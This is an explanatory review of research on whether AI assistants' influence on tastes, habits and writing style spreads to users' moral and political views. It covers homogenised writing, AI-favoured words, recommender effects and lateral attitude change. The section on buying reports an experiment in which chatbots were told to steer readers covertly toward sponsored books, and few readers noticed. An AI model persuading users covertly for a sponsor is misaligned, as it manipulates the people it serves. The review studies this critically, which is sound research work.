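# Whether AI influence on tastes, habits and style spreads to moral and political views

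## What it would mean for a trivial influence to reach a person's values

An AI assistant is a conversational or writing tool built on a large language model. People ask assistants about abortion and taxes, but they also ask what to cook, which lamp to buy and how to word a note to a landlord. Researchers have mostly examined how assistants affect people's opinions and writing on the issue at hand, as Rahman, Sadek and Desai observe in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026). But an assistant might also change what somebody likes or how they write, and that change might then alter moral or political views the assistant never mentioned. No known experiment has tested this whole sequence, so the case for or against it has to rest on evidence about each step.

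Suppose a woman moves into a new flat and asks an AI assistant for help. Over six months she follows its advice on furniture, then on weeknight recipes, then on the phrasing of her emails. She comes to like pale wood and lentil stews, and her emails get shorter and warmer. The assistant never mentions unemployment benefits or prison sentences, but by the end she favours more generous benefits and shorter prison sentences than she did before.

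Her new tastes explain her new politics only if three things are all true. First, the assistant must have changed a taste that would otherwise have stayed the same. If every shop was selling pale wood furniture that year, she might have bought it anyway. Second, the change in her taste in tables, food or phrasing must have changed her view of prisons. Third, the effect must have lasted, or small changes must have recurred often enough to add up.

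### Attitudes, values and drift

An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) gives examples ranging from the mosquito tormenting you at night to capitalism. The woman's liking for pale wood and her view of prison sentences are both attitudes. The first is targeted, because the assistant's advice addressed it, and the second is untargeted. Spillover is a change in an untargeted attitude caused by influence on a targeted one.

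A value is broader. It is a goal, such as security or achievement, that guides judgement across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values underlies much of the research, stresses that people rank their values. Schwartz explains in *Understanding values* that most attitudes and actions have implications for more than one value, and that the trade-off between them guides the choice. Two people who care about both public safety and prisoners' welfare may still disagree about sentencing because they rank the two differently. A person's value priorities are the relative importance they report giving to different values at a given moment.

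Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Concern for other people's welfare, for instance, sits across from the pursuit of power and personal success. Hanel and colleagues describe some experimental support for this arrangement, in which raising the importance of one value also raised the importance of its neighbours and lowered that of the values opposite. So if an influence reached a person's values, we would expect neighbouring values to shift together and opposite ones to shift the other way, and probably several attitudes to change at once. A change in a single attitude, such as a view on prison sentences, would be weaker evidence that the person's values had changed.

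Value drift is a lasting change in a user's values or moral and political views over a period of using an assistant, whatever the cause. The woman's views could drift because of spillover, because she discussed politics with the assistant, or because of something in the news.

One reason to be sceptical about the second link is that psychologists usually think values shape attitudes, so that people like a policy or an object because of what they already care about. Hanel and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacking the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action directly. For a taste in furniture to alter someone's values, the influence would have to run the other way. That remains possible, since researchers in this tradition have mostly looked for effects of values on attitudes. But because the influence is usually thought to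 run from values to attitudes, the ordinary correlation between them lends little support to the idea that tastes change values.

### How trivial is trivial?

A trivial domain covers tastes, habits and style with no evident moral or political content, such as food, music, products or phrasing. The definition says "evident" because an attitude that looks trivial may still carry moral weight for the person who holds it. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), distinguish attitudes that people experience as preferences, as conventions and as moral imperatives. Preferences for colours or music are close to arbitrary, and people readily tolerate others who differ. Driving on the correct side of the road is a convention, which is wrong to break at home but doesn't apply in countries that drive on the other side. People treat their moral convictions much more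 like facts that hold everywhere. Skitka and colleagues argue that moral weight is nonetheless a matter of degree, and that finding out how much an attitude carries requires asking the person who holds it.

Eating habits can move far along that scale. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997), Rozin, Markwith and Stoess use "moralization" for the process by which something morally neutral acquires a moral component. They point out that a moral position is quite likely to prompt people to try to make their views consistent, while liking eggplant and disliking olives is unlikely to. Their survey of 103 people who avoided or were reluctant to eat meat fits this. The 36 who had started for moral or ecological reasons rejected a wider range of animal products than the 26 who had started for health reasons, scoring 23.8 against 19.9 on a scale that ran up to 27. The moral and ecological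 group also gave more reasons of other kinds for avoiding meat. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they liked the taste of meat about as much as the health group did. Because people had chosen their own motives, the survey can't establish that moralizing a food caused the wider avoidance.

If a trivial influence did reach a person's values, it would most likely do so where a taste already carries moral weight, and there the influence is no longer trivial. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019), by Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, discusses how a taste might gain that weight through "moral piggybacking", in which a person connects a habit with a principle they already hold, for example eating meat with the wrongness of killing. In the studies, people took a university course or watched a set of videos that confronted them with the suffering of farmed animals. An assistant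 that suggests lentils to the woman because they are cheap doesn't mention that suffering, so she would have to make the connection herself.

Whether people treat manners as a moral matter also varies, and more by culture. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked students which of 26 behaviours they would call "immoral". Spitting on a public street was immoral to 70% of students in Beijing and 11% of Australian and Canadian students. Translation could explain part of this gap, although bilingual students agreed almost unanimously on the Chinese term the researchers used. Some users may therefore see advice on courteous phrasing as a matter of character, while others see it as a matter of style.

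*Is a Refrigerator Good or Evil?* (Jarudi, Kreps and Bloom, 2008) found that people rated even household goods as slightly morally good. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, everyday items such as desks and refrigerators averaged about 4.9. More conservative participants gave higher moral ratings, but ratings of how much people liked the objects showed no such link with politics. The samples were small (about 40 people gave moral ratings in the second experiment), and the faintly positive score for a desk may partly reflect its usefulness. Clothing is harder to classify as trivial. Jarudi and colleagues classed high heels as socially loaded, and a fur coat or a headscarf can clearly express more than taste. An experimenter who wants a trivial influence should ask participants whether they see it as trivial.

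### Measuring transfer

To find out whether a change in taste causes a change in politics, researchers need an experiment with random assignment, in which chance decides who receives the influence. One group might get furniture advice that leans towards pale wood, while a control group gets advice without that lean or no advice. Because chance formed the groups, they should be alike on average in age, income, politics and everything else. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the advice is the likely cause.

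Tastes and political views are measured on different scales, so researchers convert effects on both to standard deviations (SD), a unit that expresses an effect relative to how much people ordinarily differ on the measure. Suppose people's answers to a seven-point question have an SD of 1.5 points. An effect of 0.40 SD is then a shift of 0.6 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 66% of it.

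The change in the targeted attitude is the first-stage effect. Without one there is nothing to spread. The transfer ratio compares what happened elsewhere with that first change:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{effect on the untargeted attitude}}{\text{effect on the targeted attitude}}$$

Suppose the advice raises liking for pale wood by 0.40 standard deviations (SD) and support for shorter prison sentences by 0.02 SD. The political shift is then 5% as large as the shift in taste. If half of the political shift remains a month later, the lasting effect is 0.01 SD. Nobody would notice a change of that size in a friend. It would matter only if a great many users shifted in the same direction, or if the influence were repeated and its effects added up.

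The political scientists Coppock and Green estimated such a ratio for newspaper opinion pieces in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* They randomly assigned people to read either no piece or one of four arguing for a libertarian position on rail funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care or banking. They then asked everyone about all four topics. Across three samples, the average effect on the topics a piece didn't discuss was 1.4% of the effect on the topic it did. The 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −8% to 6%. The data are therefore compatible with no spillover, a slight movement in the opposite direction, or a modest spillover of up to about 6%, but a ratio of 20% would fit them poorly.

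That experiment bears only on the second link, and it concerns transfer between political topics that share a theme, government waste. Transfer from taste in furniture to views on prisons might be weaker, because no theme connects them. A transfer ratio also depends on the influence, the pair of attitudes and when they are measured. It becomes very unstable when the first-stage effect is close to zero, because that effect is the denominator.

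### Changes that resemble spillover

The woman's politics could shift during her six months with the assistant without any spillover. The recipe for lentil stew might have come with a paragraph on factory farming, or the assistant might have softened a remark about people on benefits while polishing an email about a neighbour. Her views may then have changed because of that content, not because of her new taste in food. Random assignment would not rule this out, since the group that received the recipes also received the paragraph. This is why Coppock and Green require an intervention that bears directly on one attitude and not on the other. Because the assistant composes new replies each time, someone would have to check what it wrote to know whether it met that requirement.

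A common cause could also explain both changes. She moved house, and a new city, new colleagues or a new income might change both a person's taste in furniture and her politics. The two would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. The same problem arises when comparing heavy users of assistants with people who rarely use them, because the two groups probably differed beforehand, though random assignment does solve it.

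Changes in survey answers can also be momentary. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in a city where their partner would rather not live. Participants filled in a values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, some talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the control group, those who talked with an assistant shifted towards personal values, such as achievement, over social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had shrunk to near zero. The whole session typically took about half an hour.

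These conversations dealt with openly conflicting values, so the experiment doesn't test whether a change in taste can spread to a person's values. It does show that researchers who give a questionnaire straight after a chat could easily mistake a temporary shift in emphasis for a lasting change. This is probably because considerations raised in a recent conversation are easier to recall, so they influence the next few answers before the effect fades. Evidence of value drift has to include a measurement taken well after the conversation ends.

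### Routes from a taste to a conviction

The woman's change of taste could affect her politics in several ways. Through association, her fondness for lentil stew might extend to the people and causes she connects with it. A desire for consistency might lead her to revise an old opinion that conflicted with a new one. Her self-image might change if, after months of cooking without meat, she concluded that she must be the sort of person who cares about animals. If she had come to trust the assistant on tables and recipes, she might be readier to believe it about prisons. Everyday advice might alter the values she brings to a judgement, for instance by repeatedly putting her own convenience ahead of what she owes to others. Effects too small to detect after one conversation might also accumulate over hundreds.

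She would have to see some connection between prisons and pale wood to revise her view of prisons for the sake of consistency. Hanel and colleagues conclude that values and attitudes go together mainly when people draw such a connection. Influence through trust requires only that the same assistant advise her on both topics, even if they are nothing alike.

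## How far assistants change tastes, habits and style

If the woman's emails get shorter because the assistant drafts them, her output has changed, though she may not like the new style. If she buys a pale wood table because the assistant listed it first, her choice has changed. Her liking for pale wood has changed only if, in a shop without the assistant, she would now rate it higher than she used to. Only a change in liking is a change in attitude, so only that counts as a first-stage effect. Changes in output or choice might still matter later if she draws conclusions about herself from what she writes or buys. But most experiments with assistants measure output or choice, which are easy to mistake for taste.

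### Writing with suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the rest wrote alone. They scored how similar each Indian piece was to each American piece on the same topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

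With AI suggestions, Indian writers came 0.22 SD closer to Americans writing alone, while Americans came only 0.12 SD closer to Indians writing alone. The leave requests are the most informative, because they don't mention things like biryani or Diwali that would reveal the writer's country. A simple statistical classifier identified the country in 83% of the requests written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them.

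This is good evidence that AI changed what people wrote, but about half the characters in the Indian participants' AI-assisted pieces came directly from accepted suggestions. If two people let the same model write half of their essays, the essays will be more alike even if neither person has changed. Participants also did all their writing in one sitting and wrote nothing unassisted afterwards. The statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats 6,960 pairs of essays from 118 people as separate observations.

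A few favourites differed as well. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three pieces by the 36 who had suggestions. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without suggestions and 44% with them, while the share choosing Christmas hardly differed. Agarwal and colleagues say the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Participants could also have accepted "sushi" to finish a paid task without coming to like it.

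After writing, participants in the same experiment filled in a short questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, which the researchers used to check that the two national groups differed. Comparing the answers of Indians who had suggestions with those who did not would directly test whether a change in style affected their values, though with groups this small it could detect only a large effect.

Fiction shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) reports an online experiment in which writers who could use a language model's story ideas wrote stories that readers enjoyed more but that were less varied as a group. Again, the difference is in what people produced while they had help.

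Researchers have to take the assistant away to find out whether the writer has changed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 university students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. On five consecutive days, 31 of them used ChatGPT for creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object, while the other 30 worked alone. Everyone then worked alone at the end of the week and again about a month later. By the end of the week, the ChatGPT group was no longer more creative than the control group. But a month later its members' ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33, although the two groups had started out level.

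This is one of the more interesting results here because the change in people's own output lasted a month. But the study had 61 students, and the test at the end of the month was a single task about uses for a sponge. The result also concerns which ideas came to mind, which may have little to do with which ideas the students liked.

### AI-favoured words in speech

Unscripted speech is a better place than writing to look for a change in the person, because speakers can't paste in a draft. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation from podcasts. To identify the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models edit human texts and compared the texts before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then estimated how common each word would have been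 without ChatGPT, using a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts it was slightly less common than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became less common. A change in style can reverse once people notice where it came from. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. By then people had begun to recognise it as a mark of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected.

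Adoption from assistants is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in language. A podcaster might have picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, a colleague, or an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues reran their analysis 28 times, each time treating a different earlier month as ChatGPT's release date, and found no comparable rise. This makes an existing trend a less likely explanation, but it can't show that any particular speaker learned the word from an assistant.

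Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a weaker pattern in 22 million words of conversational science and technology podcasts. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 were more common in episodes from after 2022 than in those from before, and five of these increases were statistically significant. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. Synonyms not associated with AI barely changed in frequency overall. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance. The researchers also chose their words from those that had become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release, so the list could include words that were rising for unrelated reasons. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing words from the models' edits.

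*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar rise in news writing across many languages. This adds little evidence that assistants change how people themselves write, because journalists may be publishing text that an assistant wrote.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment, which gives much clearer evidence about individuals. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

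Experiments with opinionated writing assistants, which Rahman and colleagues review, measure people's views on the issue afterwards, but studies of style seldom measure whether people like the style. Yakura and colleagues came closest, by having participants choose between the two words for a pictured object. Participants picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Their preference might have changed slightly, or the word might just have been easier to recall. The test came only a few minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long either effect would last.

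People also carry an assistant's words into conversations with each other. In the first of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. The researchers had randomly set it to suggest either warm, empathic replies or formal ones that stuck to company guidelines. Each participant then spent about five minutes telling an interviewer how they would approach such work.

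Anyone doing the task would use some of the same words, so the researchers compared each person's speech with the words their own assistant had used and with the words shown to someone in the other group. The overlap was 3.00 words per utterance with their own assistant and 2.79 with the other, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The interview was about answering complaints, so part of the difference may reflect what participants had learned about the job, such as apologising to customers.

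The second experiment put 69 people into 20 teams, which worked on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. A voice assistant played recorded messages at set times. The researchers varied whether the hints were useful and whether the voice sounded human. After the assistant named one of the puzzle's main features, the share of mentions in which teams used the assistant's term rose by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points when the voice sounded human and the hints were useful. Teams given useless hints resisted the assistant's terms for the main features but adopted its words for minor items such as the gems.

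Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This change in attention is unsurprising, because hints are meant to direct attention. Riedl and colleagues call all of these effects "spillover", meaning that the assistant's influence carries over into talk between people, not that it reaches attitudes the assistant didn't target. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that people's written advice retained words from their conversations with an assistant, and there too the conversation and the advice were about the same dilemma.

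### Choosing what to buy

Concern that software might shape taste is older than chatbots. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) recounts a 2013 finding by Adomavicius and colleagues, who showed that consumers' ratings move towards the predicted rating a recommender system displays. The consumer may have enjoyed the item more, or may have been unsure what rating to give and used the displayed one as a guide, so even direct reports of liking should be interpreted with some care.

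The strongest recent evidence concerns choice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. One in five of the books on display was "sponsored", selected at random. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different ways of shopping:

| How participants shopped | Share who picked a sponsored book |
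|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Participants picking at random would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A chatbot that only reordered the books made little difference, but one instructed to persuade changed many choices. This held for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 22% of participants in the third group reported noticing any bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they persuaded people most often when they also added caveats about the other books or described them flatly.

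Salvi and colleagues offered everyone one dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. This supports the claim that people valued a book they had been talked into about as much as others valued one they had found themselves, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the chatbots had generated "genuine conviction". The chatbot groups were also no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to say they would read it within a month.

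Choices could plausibly change this much while tastes hardly change. The chatbot drew its suggestions, including the sponsored book, from the five closest matches to each request. A reader who asks for a Nordic crime novel and gets five may have almost no preference among them, so a slight push is enough to change the choice. To detect a change in liking, researchers would need ratings of the same book from people who had and hadn't heard the sales pitch. Without those ratings, the 34-point gap between the neutral and persuasive chatbots can't serve as the denominator of a transfer ratio. The typical session also lasted about 11 minutes, so nothing is known about the readers' tastes a week later.

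In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a personalised version of ChatGPT sorted films, books or podcasts for participants, who could still see every option. The new order made no significant difference to how unusual or how varied their choices were on average, although people could have picked different titles without changing either average. The result is consistent with the weak effect of position in the bookshop experiment.

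*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracks people's behaviour on the open web and finds that, after an assistant mentions a brand, users with no recent contact with that brand search for it and visit its site. The study did not observe purchases or use random assignment, so the mentions may not have caused the searches and visits. Someone who already has a particular lamp in mind might ask an assistant about it and then look it up.

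### Habits that outlast the assistant

People can keep a habit they picked up from an assistant after they stop using it, even if their tastes haven't changed, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The clearest positive result comes from Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*. They gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. They then randomly assigned them to practise on a cover letter with an AI tool that applied those principles, to practise alone, or not to practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with the tool scored 0.38 SD higher than those who had practised alone, and the gap was 0.41 SD a day later.

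Raters scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so the higher scores mean that people kept writing more like the tool when they no longer had it, as happened with the woman's emails. In a further experiment, people who only looked at a letter the tool had revised improved as much as those who had practised with it, so imitation seems to be enough to produce the improvement. Those who had practised with the tool didn't think they had learned more than the others did. Lira and colleagues did not test whether participants had come to prefer letters in this style.

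Other experiments find smaller effects. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's play in a game while it was available. In later rounds without it, the players who had been helped did only 0.08 SD better than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found a modest carry-over among less educated participants. But the follow-up came immediately and asked about the task they had just finished, and the researchers avoid calling the result learning.

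Using an assistant can also leave people with unwelcome habits. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) finds that people gave up on problems more readily once they no longer had the assistant. The effect was concentrated among the 61% of those given access who had mainly asked it for answers. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences between kinds of user may partly reflect differences that existed beforehand.

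Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, caution that someone who does worse without a tool may simply be missing the tool. That explanation doesn't fit one example they review. Medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI system later made the system's characteristic error when judging cases alone, but they were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of case it had got right. The trainees had adopted both the good and bad parts of a way of judging cases, which they could do without any change in their tastes.

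## Whether liking spreads by association

Suppose the assistant has made the woman like plain, uncluttered furniture more than she used to. Her new liking might spread to other things just because she associates them with the furniture, without any reasoning on her part. Psychologists have tested this kind of spread in experiments that didn't involve assistants, and these experiments bear on the second link, from one attitude to another. Repetition and pairing, which can create a liking in the first place, belong to the first link, and an assistant could easily supply both.

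### Repetition and pairing

People tend to like something more after coming across it repeatedly, even if nobody has argued for it and nothing good happened at the time. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968, and experimenters have since found it with drawings, photographs, music and nonsense words. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people experience that ease as liking. Another is that people are slightly wary of anything new, and this wariness fades when nothing bad happens.

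More repetition doesn't always produce more liking. Across 268 curves estimated from 81 articles, liking typically rose over the early exposures, levelled off and then fell. If *n* is the number of exposures, the curve looks roughly like this, with *b* and *c* both positive:

$$\text{liking} = a + bn - cn^2$$

Each exposure adds a little less liking than the one before, and liking peaks when *n* reaches *b*/2*c*. Where the peak falls depends on the material, and liking declined after it for things people saw but not for things they heard. An assistant that recommended pale wood in every conversation might eventually put the woman off it.

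Exposure can also increase liking for things that resemble the familiar one. Dickel (2012), in *Attitudes in Context*, cites a finding that people who had repeatedly seen certain faces came to like similar-looking strangers more.

In a typical evaluative conditioning experiment, people repeatedly see a neutral picture together with one they find pleasant or unpleasant, and they come to like the neutral picture more or less accordingly. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 SD (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). The effect was larger when people noticed which items were paired. About 70% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any one pairing.

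An assistant could create such pairings through its choice of words. If it calls plain rooms "calm" and crowded ones "fussy", the woman keeps seeing the first style paired with pleasant words and the second with unpleasant ones. It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. The review article *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023) lists relevance to everyday life among the field's most important open questions.

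Pairing seems to have less effect when people already have an opinion than when something is new to them. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) is a meta-analysis of attempts to use pairing to change existing attitudes and behaviour, with 505 effects from 23,845 people. The average effect was only 0.21 SD, and it was smaller after a delay. There were also some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies which found nothing may have gone unpublished. This average isn't strictly comparable with the one from the earlier analysis, because it also includes effects on behaviour and intentions.

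### The lateral attitude change model

Lateral attitude change occurs when an attempt to influence someone's attitude toward one thing changes their attitudes toward related things. Tina Glaser and colleagues proposed a model of it in 2015. Linne, Glaser and Bohner (2024) explain the model with the example of a used-car dealer trying to sell an electric car.

The sales pitch first gives the customer a warmer gut reaction to the car. That warmth then spreads to whatever the customer associates with the car, such as other electric cars, the dealer's other stock, or bicycles and buses, which also seem environmentally friendly. Finally, the customer accepts the gut reaction unless they think the matter over and reject it.

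A customer who accepts a dealer's praise for a car ends up liking both the car and related things, such as buses, better, which is called generalisation. But the customer might decide that the dealer is untrustworthy, which is a reason to discount the praise for this car, and probably for the dealer's other cars, but has no bearing on buses. The customer could then leave with a better opinion of buses and an unchanged opinion of the car. This is displacement, in which a related attitude changes and the targeted one does not.

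Displacement would be an exception to the rule that influence can't spread without a first-stage effect. A user might not adopt a taste that an assistant recommends, yet still be influenced by the recommendation on other matters. Anyone who checked only whether users had adopted the taste would miss this, and the transfer ratio would be undefined because the first-stage effect would be zero.

*Lateral Attitude Change* (Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues, 2020) sets out the model's predictions about how similarity affects generalisation and displacement. In generalisation, the most similar things should change most, and the effect should shrink steadily as similarity falls. In displacement, moderately similar things should change most, because people's reasons for rejecting the message also apply to the things most like its subject, while very different things gain little from the initial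 liking.

Dickel's dissertation includes an early version of the model, in which people may also have a reason not to extend a new liking to related things. If they later forget the reason, the liking may spread then. A questionnaire given straight after a conversation could therefore miss some spillover.

### How far liking travels

The spread of liking is easiest to find among members of the same category. In *Generalization Effects in Evaluative Conditioning*, Glaser and Kuchenbrandt (2017) introduced students to two invented tribes of aliens, one with antennae on their heads and the other with triangles. In the first of four experiments, 111 students saw four members of each tribe, six times each. Pleasant landscapes always followed one tribe and unpleasant landscapes the other. The students then rated aliens they had not seen before.

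Half the students had learned about the tribes before the pairings. Their ratings of the new aliens differed by 1.34 SD depending on which tribe had appeared with the pleasant landscapes. The other half learned about the tribes only afterwards, and their ratings differed by 0.42 SD, which could be due to chance. So liking spread mainly when people had the category in mind while forming their preference. Both figures are larger than a comparison with a control group would give, because each compares people who learned to prefer one tribe with people who learned to prefer the other.

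Attitudes toward real groups seem harder to change. Glaser and Kuchenbrandt describe an earlier experiment in which Olson and Fazio paired pictures of Black people with positive material. Participants' stated attitudes toward Black people did not improve, and the trend was slightly negative. The evidence that their automatic reactions changed was also weak.

Changes in attitudes toward consumer products have generally spread to similar products. *Lateral attitude change* (Linne, Glaser and colleagues, 2020) describes three experiments in which a total of 471 people read positive and negative ratings of products. Participants changed their opinions of those products and of similar products the ratings hadn't mentioned. The more similar the product, the more their opinion changed. This is good evidence that one trivial attitude can affect another, but the researchers did not look for effects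 on moral or political views.

Experiments with more serious topics show that the effect spreads only to closely related ones. Cruz (2019), in *Lateral attitude change on environmental issues*, gave people a message for or against action on climate change. Their views on recycling and alternative energy changed too, but their views on gun control and mandatory vaccination did not. All of these topics are political, so being political was evidently not enough for the change to spread from one to another.

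Brannon, DeJong and Gawronski (2019), in *Determinants of Lateral Attitude Change*, found the same pattern in three experiments with 982 people. Attitudes spread between antibiotics and growth-promoting hormones, for example, but not between the hormones and a gluten-free diet. The spread did not depend on how certain people were of the targeted attitude, or on how much moral conviction they attached to it. These results therefore give no sign that a taste with moral weight affects more of a person's other attitudes by association than a taste without it. Moral weight could still matter in other ways, such as through a desire to make one's views consistent.

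The clearest failure to find any spread comes from Bohner, Linne and colleagues (2020), in a separate report also titled *Lateral Attitude Change*. Their study had 180 participants, including a control group that read a short neutral description. The others, students at Bielefeld University, read five strong arguments against an unconditional basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Some were told that the arguments came from a majority (80%) of students there, and others that they came from a minority (20%).

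Both sets of arguments lowered support for a basic income. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average attitude was +25 in the control group, −9 among those who read the majority's arguments and −6 among those who read the minority's. These are shifts of between 0.5 and 0.6 SD. Attitudes did not reliably change on any of the four other topics: longer primary schooling, teaching children with mental disabilities in ordinary schools, online supermarkets, and quotas for women in senior management.

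The result is more informative because the researchers had measured beforehand how closely people connected these topics. They asked one set of people how likely someone who changed their mind on one topic would be to change it on another. They also compared how people rated the topics on general qualities, to find similarities that people might not notice themselves. Both measures showed that quotas for women were close to a basic income, yet attitudes toward quotas still did not change. But with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

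The study was modelled on an American one by Alvaro and Crano, in which students who heard a minority of their peers argue for stricter gun control changed their views on whether gay men should serve in the military. People might fear this kind of distant, unnoticed influence on moral views from an assistant. The Bielefeld study did not reproduce the effect. The minority persuaded its participants, so the conditions for displacement never arose. Ordinary generalisation could still have occurred, but it didn't.

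Only one of the recent experiments comes close to testing whether an everyday preference can affect a socially charged opinion. In the first study in *Extended Persuasion* (Bustos, Paredes and colleagues, 2025), 213 students were randomly assigned to list either good or bad things about the Mediterranean diet. Those who listed good things liked the diet about 1.4 points more on a nine-point scale. The students then gave their opinion of overweight people in what looked like an unrelated study, and the two groups' opinions did not reliably differ.

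Bustos and colleagues emphasise a different result, that opinions of the diet and of overweight people were more closely related among students who had written down many thoughts than among those who had written few. But the students chose how much to write, and people who think more about diet may already have connected it with weight. In a second study, they varied how much people could think by having them memorise a long or short number while reading a message about coffee. Attitudes to coffee carried over more to chocolate when people could think freely. If that is generally true, quick advice about furniture should affect the woman's other views less than advice she mulls over.

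### Testing whether rejected influence leaks out

Displacement has been much harder to produce than generalisation, partly because people are bad at rejecting an influence completely. Linne and colleagues told some participants not to trust the product ratings, which weakened generalisation but did not produce displacement.

Bohner, Elleringmann and colleagues tried a more direct instruction. They showed 201 women two space aliens, one paired with pleasant pictures and the other with unpleasant ones. They then told half of the women that such pairings influence people and asked them to behave as if they had never seen the pairings. The instruction did not reliably reduce the effect on the women's ratings. On a scale from −100 to +100, ratings of the two aliens differed by about 15 points, and ratings of other aliens resembling them differed by about 11.

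The spread was therefore roughly three-quarters as large as the direct effect, compared with 1.4% between political topics in Coppock and Green's study. Spread is probably close to its strongest among aliens that look alike, since people have no other information about them. Contrary to the model, the degree of resemblance made no difference. But all the aliens in each set had the same skin colour and the same kind of chin and ears, so their resemblance may have varied too little to show an effect.

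The same experiment also casts doubt on the model's explanation of the process. To measure gut reactions, the researchers flashed each alien for a third of a second before an unfamiliar Chinese character and asked whether the character seemed pleasant. According to the model, women who tried to disregard the pairings should have kept their gut reaction and rejected it only on reflection. Instead, their considered ratings still reflected the pairings, but their gut reactions did not.

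The best evidence for displacement comes from essay grading. Linne, Glaser and Bohner asked 124 students to grade an essay about a famous scientist. The students then learned that a professor had given it either a very good or a very poor grade. They graded it again, then graded a second essay by a different writer. The researchers had chosen professor's grades so extreme that they expected students to ignore them.

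On average, students who had seen the professor's good grade marked the first essay 0.48 SD more favourably than those who had seen the poor one, and the effect generalised to the second essay, which they marked 0.61 SD more favourably. But 65 of the students had left their grade for the first essay unchanged. Among them, the professor's grade made no difference to the first essay and a difference of 0.73 SD to the second, which is the pattern expected from displacement.

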